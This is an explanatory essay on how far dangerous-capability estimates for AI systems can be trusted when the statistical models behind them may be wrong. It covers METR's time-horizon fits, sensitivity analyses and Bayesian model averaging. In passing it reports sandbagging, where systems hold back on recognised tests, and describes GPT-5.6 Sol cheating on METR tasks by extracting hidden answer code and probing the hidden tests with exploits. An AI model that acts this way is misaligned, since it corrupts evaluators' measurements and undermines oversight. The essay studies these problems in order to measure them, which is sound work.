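# Weighing dangerous-capability estimates when the models behind them may be wrong

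## The estimate, the decision and three kinds of uncertainty

Large AI developers test their most advanced systems before release to see whether they could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into protected computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Researchers call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. Companies and governments rely partly on them for highly consequential decisions about release, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that over 100 experts helped prepare.

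A test yields a score, but the decision depends on an estimate of what the system could do in the hands of someone who means harm. Evaluators use a statistical or causal model to get from the score to the estimate, and that model may be wrong. Like evaluators, economists and climate policymakers have to decide how far to trust such estimates and how cautiously to act on them. Much of the theory comes from economics.

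Below, "model" is used in the statistical sense of a probabilistic description that turns evidence into an estimate, such as a curve that links the length of a task to the chance of success. AI developers also use "model" to mean the AI itself, so "system" is used here for the AI under test.

### What the tests measure

Dangerous capability has several components. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language systems, separates a system's knowledge, how well it refuses, and how harmful its answers are. Testing only knowledge overstates the danger if the system refuses to give out the hazardous facts it has learned. A system that refuses most requests can still give usable instructions on the few it answers, so its refusal rate alone understates the danger. The harmfulness of the answers is also hard to interpret unless we know how often the system gives any.

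OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) excludes refusals from the capability measurement and counts them later, as safeguards. Evaluators try to approximate everything that an adversary could extract from a system. They test a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a system use tools and work through long tasks).

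The developer must then compare the result with a threshold, which describes in words something a system might be able to do. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical capability carries a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a system counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal.

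Nobody can put that description on a test paper. OpenAI's automated tests measure proxies instead, and each proxy has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the system may have reached the real one. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results together with other evidence, and its judgement is explicitly holistic. (This is the wording of April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework.)

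Even spectacular results leave a gap between proxy and threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a system built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the system had helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That count does not show how much the researchers contributed, and half of the cyber threshold concerns what the system can do without them.

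### How a score becomes an estimate

Evaluators often report a score as if it were the capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is always an inference, because reading a score as capability presupposes some theory of what being capable means. Most AI tests silently adopt the simplest theory available, which psychologists call classical test theory:

observed score = true score + random error

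On this view every question is equally informative and the average is the answer. Item response theory, which psychologists also developed for human examinees, starts from a hidden ability θ and gives the chance of a correct answer to question *i* as

P(correct) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, bᵢ is the difficulty of the question, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong examinees from weak ones. Two systems with the same average can now come out with different abilities, depending on which questions they missed.

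Jo and Wilson tried several such theories on seven openly available language systems and eight tasks. The two theories above mostly ranked the systems alike but differed in the ability they inferred from a score. For example, one system had the same accuracy on two tasks but received a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. Jo and Wilson also compared two models that break performance down into skills. The one that included "world knowledge" as a separate skill gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning, because it could attribute some wrong answers to missing knowledge. The experiment shows that the choice of model matters, but it used ordinary language tasks, so it doesn't measure how much the choice matters for a cyberattack test. Jo and Wilson do not claim to know which theory is correct.

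Both theories treat errors as random noise. AI systems break that assumption because their performance shifts systematically with the phrasing of a question, the settings, the surrounding conversation and the computing power they may use on an answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that if scores are still rising at the largest amount of computing power tested, the test has captured only part of what the system can do. A flat curve is also hard to interpret, because more computing power might not help, or the test might have given the system no way to use it.

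When all systems score near the top of a test, the evaluator needs an even more elaborate method. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) starts with existing capability estimates for a set of reference systems. Its procedure infers a new system's capability by comparing that system's test transcripts with those of the reference systems. Any error in the reference estimates can then carry over to the new estimate.

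Changing the measure does not remove the inference either. OpenAI has proposed basing capability limits on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a system predicts how a text continues. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare across laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

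### Risk, model ambiguity and model misspecification

Economists have long distinguished uncertainty within a model from uncertainty about the model. *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021) traces this distinction to Frank Knight, John Maynard Keynes and Kenneth Arrow. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (2023), Aydogan, Berger and colleagues split uncertainty about the model in two, for three layers in all, and measured people's attitudes to each layer with real money.

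Risk is uncertainty about the outcome when one knows the correct probability model. Suppose a curve linking task length to success is correct and gives a system a 30% chance of completing a ten-hour hacking task. The evaluator still does not know whether the next attempt will succeed.

Model ambiguity is uncertainty about which model in a stated set is correct. Suppose the longest task in the test takes two hours, and two curves fit the results equally well. For ten-hour tasks, one curve gives a success rate of 30% and the other gives 5%. An evaluator who is sure that one of the curves is right, but cannot tell which, faces ambiguity on top of risk.

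Model misspecification is the possibility that no model in the set is correct. For example, the system may have recognised the test and held back. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report it from experiments. If the system did this, both curves would describe how it behaves under test rather than what it can do.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) draws the same distinction among risk, ambiguity and misspecification. Let *p* be one fully specified probability distribution and *Q* the stated set of such distributions. Risk is the uncertainty that remains once *p* is fixed. Ambiguity is doubt about which member of *Q* is correct, assuming that one of them is. Misspecification is doubt about whether *Q* contains the correct distribution at all.

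Aydogan and colleagues allow a decision-maker to treat an expert's model as an instance of risk when the expert states the probability of an event. This covers capability estimates, though "risk" fits them a little awkwardly because whether a system has a given capability is not a matter of chance. Disagreement among experts adds ambiguity, and the possibility that all of them are wrong adds misspecification.

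The distinction between ambiguity and misspecification matters in practice because it affects what more testing can show. If one of the two curves is correct, enough ten-hour tasks will eventually show which, but if the system holds back on every test, a thousand more tasks will only identify the curve that best fits the held-back results. One could always add models to the set until it included the true one, and the finance paper acknowledges that the distinction "may appear artificial". It answers that a list of rival parameter values rarely captures what a modeller is unsure about.

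In Daniel Ellsberg's classic thought experiment on ambiguity, an urn holds *N* balls in two colours in unknown proportion. There are exactly *N* + 1 possible mixtures, and one of them must be right. Evaluators of AI systems face a harder problem because they have no list of possibilities that is certain to include the right one.

### Structured and unstructured models

An evaluator who admits that every model in the set may be wrong needs a way to represent how they could be wrong. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) does this by distinguishing structured models from unstructured ones. A structured model has a substantive basis in scientific evidence, a theoretical argument, or parameters that are meaningful to the person using them. Examples include a success curve borrowed from psychometrics and a security specialist's step-by-step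 account of how an attack would unfold. An unstructured model has no such basis and isn't proposed as a description of the system. Its only use is to show how a decision would fare if the structured models were wrong.

The formal treatment gives less weight to unstructured models that are far from the structured set, because the available information makes them less plausible. This keeps the analysis from concluding only that anything might happen. It also responds to the common remark among statisticians that all models are wrong, which is not useful by itself. Researchers simplify models on purpose so that they can understand and criticise them, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues want to keep the simple models while guarding against their errors.

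### A running case

Suppose an evaluator has two structured models of the same system. One gives a 2% chance that the system has a dangerous capability, and the other gives 10%. The developer must choose between ordinary and stronger safeguards.

| Choice | Loss if the capability is present | Loss if it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Release with ordinary safeguards | 100 units | 0 |
| Release with stronger safeguards | 8 units (12 in a variant) | 8 units (12 in a variant) |

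All of these numbers are invented, and published frameworks offer little to replace them with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, found that OpenAI's statements of acceptable risk include no quantitative probabilities. The example is also simpler than a real decision, because stronger safeguards remove the whole loss and there are only two packages to choose between.

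Ordinary release has an expected loss of 2 units under the 2% model and 10 units under the 10% model. If stronger safeguards mean a loss of 8 units, ordinary release is the better choice under the 2% model, and the safeguards are better under the 10% model. If they mean a loss of 12 units, ordinary release is better under both, and a developer who still wanted the safeguards would need a reason from outside the two models. One such reason might be the possibility that the true figure is 15%, though nobody has argued for that figure.

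### Belief, attitude and the discount

Here, a belief is how likely an evaluator thinks it is that the capability is present, and an attitude is how cautiously the evaluator acts on that belief. Two evaluators can share a belief but differ in attitude. If both put the probability at 5%, ordinary release has an expected loss of 5 units, yet one might accept a loss of 8 units to use the stronger safeguards while the other would not.

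An uncertainty premium is the expected value of a prospect minus the sure amount a person would accept in its place. The evaluator who would pay 8 units to escape an expected loss of 5 has a premium of at least 3. Some of that may be risk aversion, which she would show just as much if the probabilities were known. Her attitude to uncertainty, in the strict sense, is only the part that arises because the probabilities are unknown.

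Outsiders will find it hard to distinguish a company's belief about a capability from its attitude to risk. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra system had Critical cyber capability. OpenAI tightened security at once and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) first stated a belief that Astra met the threshold. The August measures would make equal sense for a company that thought the capability probable and for one that thought it unlikely but was very cautious.

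Aggregation and discounting are also separate operations. Aggregation combines several estimates into one, as when an evaluator merges 2% and 10% into a figure between them. A discount is an adjustment that she makes to the estimate or the action because she distrusts a model. Aggregation can't replace a discount, because if both models rest on the same flawed test, so does any average of their estimates. It is also a mistake to count the same doubt twice, by raising the estimate because the test looks weak and then demanding an extra margin of safety for the same reason.

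Discounting an estimate because you distrust the model behind it can raise the estimate as well as lower it. Suppose an evaluator would put the chance of a capability at 10% without any test, and she gives a particular test model half her trust, so her final estimate is halfway between 10% and the model's figure. Her distrust lowers an alarming 40% to 25%, and raises a reassuring 1% to 5.5%.

Real tests give reasons for both corrections. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that reach right answers on multiple-choice tests through shortcuts, which raises their scores, and systems that underperform when evaluated, which lowers them. OpenAI's framework treats any single attempt to draw out a system's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in use. This is reasonable, because a failure to show a skill is weaker evidence than a display of it. But the bound applies only to the tasks on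 the test. If the test rewards recall and the harm requires skilled work over several weeks, a high score can still overstate the danger.

Under the cautious decision rule that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose, greater fear of misspecification can only make ordinary release look worse, because the rule gives more weight to alternative models in which release goes badly. This effect comes from the caution built into the rule and is no reason to think the capability more likely.

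Caution also has a downside, which the running case represents as 8 or 12 units. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

The literature uses "elicitation" for three activities that bear on different parts of the problem. Capability elicitation supplies evidence: it tries to get a system to show the most it can do, through better tools, settings or further training. Expert elicitation is a structured way of obtaining people's beliefs, in the form of probability judgements. One such procedure is the Delphi method, in which a panel answers successive questionnaires and moves towards consensus. Preference elicitation infers attitudes from choices, as when Aydogan and colleagues worked out how much their subjects would pay to avoid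 each layer of uncertainty. A laboratory could be excellent at capability elicitation without knowing its own staff's attitudes to uncertainty.

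## Testing how far an estimate depends on its model

An evaluator can find out how much an estimate depends on its model by fitting other reasonable models to the same test results. She first lists the choices behind the estimate, such as the shape of the curve, which tasks to include and how to score an attempt. Then she changes those choices, one at a time and in combination, and recalculates the estimate.

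Some of the alternatives will fit badly, so she also checks how well each model predicts results it wasn't fitted to. The usual way is to leave out a family of similar tasks, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the system's results on that family. Leaving out a single task would make the check too easy, because near-copies of that task would stay in the data.

She then reports two ranges side by side. The sampling interval shows how far the estimate might move with a different draw of tasks and attempts, assuming the model is correct. The spread across models shows how far the estimate moves when the model changes.

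Whether a spread in estimates matters depends on the decision. In the running case, safeguards that cost 8 units are worth having if the probability of the capability is above 8%, and safeguards that cost 12 units are worth having if it is above 12%. The two models' estimates are 2% and 10%. A developer who only wants to minimise expected loss therefore needs to settle which model is right if the safeguards cost 8 units, but not if they cost 12, because both estimates are below 12%.

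METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, has examined its best-known measure in this way. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, at which a fitted curve gives a system an even chance of success. It measures general technical skill rather than any particular danger, but METR prioritizes measuring systems when the result will help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously.

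### The time-horizon model

Version 1.1 of METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an outside reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate of the time instead.

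Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits this curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(b(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the same S-shaped function that appears in item response theory. The fitting procedure chooses *h* and *b* separately for each system. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the success rate is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *b* controls how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. (It has nothing to do with the bᵢ that stood for a question's difficulty earlier.)

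Rearranging the formula gives the length of task at which the system succeeds with any chosen probability *p*:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For 80% success, 1/*p* − 1 is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*). With *h* = 12 hours and a slope of *b* = 0.6, that is 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. With the same *h* and a slope of 1, it would be 3 hours.

Two numbers fix the entire curve, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. One of the method's main authors pointed out in a note for METR that a system's 80% horizon can fall when the system gets better at very hard tasks, because the curve becomes flatter. The formula also extends beyond the data. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, it gives a 20% chance of success on a task of about 120 hours, four times the length of the longest task in the suite.

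Some task families contain up to 20 similar tasks, so when METR fits the curve, it weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR gets the sampling interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing families, tasks and attempts at random from those it has and refitting the curve each time. The resulting intervals are wide. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the note, it was not known whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

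### Refitting Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR published a sensitivity analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was then the longest METR had measured. Few tasks are that long, so the data constrain this part of the curve only weakly, and the estimate depends more on modelling assumptions.

METR had just corrected a plain mistake in its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on steep slopes. Such penalties, known as regularization, are commonly used to stop a model from fitting noise, but this one pulled every slope towards zero for no good reason and made the curves too shallow. Removing it on 3 March lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of older systems.

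The other changes METR tried involved choices with no clearly right answer, such as the shape of the curve. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, yet AI systems occasionally fail them. When the curve is fitted, a failure where it predicted 99.9% success counts ten times as heavily as one where it predicted 50%. The fitting therefore flattens the curve so that it predicts more failures on short tasks, which also stretches its other end towards longer tasks.

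METR showed how strong this effect is by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitting the curve. The altered results were at least as good as the real ones on every task, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimated 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

METR then tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve. One capped the success rate at 99.5%, some had thicker tails, and some followed the data without any fixed formula. For recent systems, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Whether METR's usual curve is too generous or too harsh therefore depends on which horizon is being estimated.

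The choice of tasks had a larger effect on Opus 4.6. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Without these tasks, the system's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other systems' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the system had memorised the ones behind the drop. Those tasks belong to RE-Bench, a set of five research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of the five, which Opus 4.5 had never completed. As far as METR could tell, the high scores were legitimate, and it suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

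The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest estimates in a noisy set tend to be too high, so many of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks, which probably inflates the longest horizons.

Nobody can take the noise out of the data, but one can add more and watch what happens. METR used a technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It multiplied the task lengths by random errors, made 200 noisy copies of the dataset at each of several noise levels, and refitted the curve to every copy. It then described the average change in the horizon as

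horizon with extra noise = observed horizon × e^(cλ)

where λ is the amount of added noise, as a multiple of the noise already present, and *c* comes from the simulations. Setting λ to −1 extends the trend back to a dataset with no noise at all. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise raises the horizon by a little under 60% on average, so removing it lowers the horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

This correction is very uncertain because it relies on a part of the trend that nobody has observed. Even in the range METR simulated, doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR couldn't rule out any true reduction between 0 and 60%. A cruder check, which capped task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

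METR also combined some of these changes. The table gives the resulting 50% horizons for Opus 4.6. The approximate figures follow from the percentage changes that METR reports. (The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, and treats a failure on a task much as a medical study treats a death.)

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, adjusted for noise | Private tasks only | Private tasks, adjusted for noise |
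|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with one slope for all systems | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | about 5 h 45 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | about 7 h 25 min | 5 h 13 min |

No single change in the table lowers the estimate by more than about 40%, but together they bring it below half of the headline figure. An evaluator who varied one choice at a time would miss this combined effect. The choices also interact. The three curves' estimates differ by more than three hours on the raw data and by about an hour after the noise adjustment, which suggests that much of the difference came from how each curve handles noisy task lengths.

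### Predicting the missing families

For each system, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and compared how well the curves predicted the missing results. The logistic curve with a single slope for all systems predicted best on both of METR's error measures. Giving every system its own slope apparently adds more noise than information. The standard logistic, the Weibull curve and several others did almost as well as the best curve.

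METR's standard curve puts Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but the curve that predicted best puts it at about 8 hours 20 minutes. If a developer had set a limit of ten hours (an invented figure), the choice of curve would determine whether the system exceeded it.

But a test on missing families can only compare the curves over the task lengths in the suite. METR's published figures imply a slope of about 0.6 for the standard curve and 0.84 for the shared-slope curve. The two curves give success rates of 82% and 86% on a one-hour task, and 56% and 51% on an eight-hour task. These differences are so small that the curves are hard to tell apart with data from only a few long tasks. On a 100-hour task, the standard curve gives 22% and the shared-slope curve gives 11%. If an evaluator is worried about a project that would take a skilled person 100 hours, her estimate doubles or halves depending on which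 curve she uses, and the suite can't directly settle that choice.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

An estimate can depend even more heavily on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public system it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests would check.

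METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, at least nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

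Averaging these figures would make little sense, because they rest on different ideas of what METR is trying to measure. A system that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate its skill. Scoring the attempt as a success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. An evaluator worried about hacking might be more interested in the loophole, but the length of the task is a poor guide to how difficult the exploit was.

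Cheating detection adds another source of error. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it maintains its measurements, software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the scores. A missed cheat would be counted as a success, and a few of these on the longest tasks could change the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol substantially.

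METR did not describe any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the system's capabilities. But based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems in software and research work, would not make fully automated AI research possible, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

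That was reasonable, since an evaluator who loses one source of evidence should look at the others. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the replacement evidence. A long-term trend predicts the capabilities of an ordinary new system fairly well, but it is poor evidence of whether this system is an exception. The other scores came from the developer, OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

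### Alternatives that nobody listed

Refitting covers only the alternatives that somebody has thought of, so it shows the effect of model ambiguity but not of misspecification. Comparing predictions on missing families doesn't show the effect of misspecification either, because it ranks the listed models without showing that any of them is correct.

For example, one of the eleven alternatives METR tried was a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to follow the data. METR fitted a separate spline to each system, and this didn't predict as well as the logistic curve with a shared slope. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted one spline to all 26 systems, which gave them much more evidence about where the curve should bend. They tested two versions, again on families left out of the fitting, and both scored better than METR's shared-slope logistic on all twelve measures of predictive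 accuracy.

On the new curve, tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. METR's formula assumes a straight line throughout. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some of the older systems with horizons of a few minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, which reflected uncertainty about the sample of tasks but not about the straight-line relationship.

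Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's usual fitting method overstates how much independent evidence repeated attempts provide. The simple fit assumes that attempts by the same system on the same task are independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of attempts should be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. METR reports the same pattern on its measurements page for OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A sixth or eighth attempt at a task therefore adds rather little evidence, much less than a new task would.

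Most of the gain in accuracy came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the discovery is weaker evidence about today's most capable ones. The new model also gives each system a general ability score that doesn't refer to human time, and after rescaling, these scores nearly match METR's old horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its conversion into minutes and hours is inaccurate.

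The list of alternatives also affects whether the estimates seem too high or too low. Most of the changes in METR's March analysis lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems, so a reader who saw only that analysis might discount any new figure by a third. The alternatives would have looked less one-sided if METR had included a different treatment of failed human attempts. METR calculates human times from successful attempts only, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and counted the failed attempts as evidence that tasks take longer than the successes suggest, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. AI wrote practically all of the code for that analysis, so it should be checked independently, but the reasoning is sound enough to include it among the alternatives.

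### The tasks or the analysis

METR thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the analysis does. It argues that reasonable changes to the analysis generally keep an estimate inside the sampling interval, while a different set of tasks can move it a great deal. There is good evidence for the second claim. When METR (2026) expanded its suite from about 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. METR changed its testing software at the same time, so the tasks may not explain the entire difference.

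The first half is harder to defend as a general rule, given what Nguyen and Fithian found about the older systems. Whether it holds also depends on what counts as analysis. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%. But if METR's timed workers were all faster or slower than the intended standard, by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate of horizons was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every variation.

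Critics also object to the claim that the sampling interval already accounts for the selection of tasks. Bootstrapping redraws tasks from the suite METR built, so it can show how the estimate would change with more or fewer tasks of those kinds, but not with kinds of task METR never wrote. All the tasks in the suite are self-contained and have a clear test of success that a computer can apply, and developers train their systems extensively on problems of this sort.

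METR concedes much of this. According to its note on limitations, METR mostly writes tasks that systems can't yet do but may manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection. The same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and operating a computer screen than for software tasks, a gap far larger than any interval in the software results.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's November 2026 essay, makes the sharpest version of this complaint by comparing benchmark horizons with data from inside AI companies. In the companies' real research work, their systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

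Those ratios somewhat overstate the case against METR. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from a separate index of general capability, not measured by METR. METR's human times are also based on a competent newcomer to the project, and Naam reports that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect specialists' time, adjusting for a tenfold difference in speed would leave a gap of only three or four times. That gap would still be larger than most of the effects in the March analysis, and fitting a different curve would not have revealed it. The comparison supports METR's belief that the tasks matter most, but it also suggests that METR's intervals are too narrow as a guide to real work.

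METR has since changed the tasks. On 8 May 2026 it warned on its measurements page that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. It published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they kept improving on tasks with checkable answers.

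Longer tasks should better constrain the far end of the curve, where the fits for Opus 4.6 disagreed most. They could also expose new problems with the curve's shape. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily with the time a task takes humans beyond the present range, and a model that assumes a straight line would not show where that relationship stops holding.

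An evaluator can still report a doubt when she has no alternative model to represent it. METR did something like this in a separate investigation, published in November 2026, of how fast Anthropic's systems are improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR also estimated the overall speed-up in progress, a broader quantity than the scores, giving a best guess of about two and a range from 1.3 to 3. Others can recalculate the first range from the same data, but the second also depends on METR's judgement, so a reader has to decide how far to trust METR.

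## Combining models when all of them may be wrong

When several models fit the same test results, an evaluator can average their estimates instead of choosing one. In the running case, equal weights on the 2% and 10% models give an average of 6%, below the 8% at which the cheaper safeguards become worth having. If the 10% model gets four fifths of the weight, the average is 8.4% and the safeguards are worth having, so the developer's choice can depend on the weights.

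### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian statistics has a standard method for setting the weights, called Bayesian model averaging. The evaluator first gives each model a prior weight, which is how probable she thinks it is that this model is the correct one. Once she has the test results, *y*, she revises the weight of model *k*:

p(Mₖ | y) = p(y | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(y | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

The term p(y | Mₖ), the marginal likelihood, is how probable the model made those results. If the model has unknown parameters, such as the slope of a curve, she averages over the values they might take, giving more weight to the values that seemed plausible beforehand. The combined estimate of any quantity Δ is then

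p(Δ | y) = Σₖ p(Δ | Mₖ, y) p(Mₖ | y)

For example, suppose the two models in the running case start with equal weights, and the test results are four times as probable under the 10% model as under the 2% model. The weights become 80% and 20%, and the weighted average is 8.4%.

This works well if one of the models is correct and the priors are sound. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, in their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, called a list of models closed if it contains the correct one. Such a list leaves only model ambiguity. They called a list complete if the analyst believes a fuller model but uses simpler ones for convenience. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) explains that the list is open if she knows the correct model is missing and cannot write it down, perhaps because she lacks the time or expertise. An open list involves misspecification, and *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out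 cross-validation for model selection"* (2018) argues that real problems are almost always open.

With an open list, more data can make the weights more misleading. They gather on the single model closest to the truth, even if it isn't very close. (Closeness here means Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how far a model's log probabilities for new results fall short of the true ones on average.)

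Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give a simple example. The data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the analyst has eight candidate models, which are bell curves of the same width centred on 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. None is correct, but the ones at 3 and 4 are both fairly close. If all eight start with equal weights, the odds in favour of 3 over 4 after *n* observations with average ȳ are

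e^(n(3.5 − ȳ))

If the average is exactly 3.4, the odds are about 4.5 to 1 after 15 observations and 22,000 to 1 after 100. By then the analyst is almost certain of a wrong model that is only slightly better than its neighbour. If the truth were centred on 20, the weight would shift to the candidate at 8 even faster.

Which candidate wins can also depend on luck. About one in six samples of 100 observations would have an average above 3.5, and those samples would favour the candidate at 4, often by a large margin. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) describes this as a general problem with misspecified models, in which the weights collapse too readily onto one of several models that predict about equally well, and a fresh dataset can change which one.

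Two other features of the method would trouble an evaluator. The weights can depend heavily on how vague she was about a model's parameters before the test. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter whose estimate will probably lie between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to a scale of 1,000 hardly affects the estimate, but it divides the model's weight by about 100. The weights also depend on how many similar models are on the list. Adding a second copy of the candidate at 4, with the same prior weight as the others, doubles the weight on that prediction relative to the rest. If an evaluator lists five slight variations on the logistic curve and one curve of a different kind, all with equal prior weight, she gives the logistic family five times the prior weight of the other curve without having any evidence for it.

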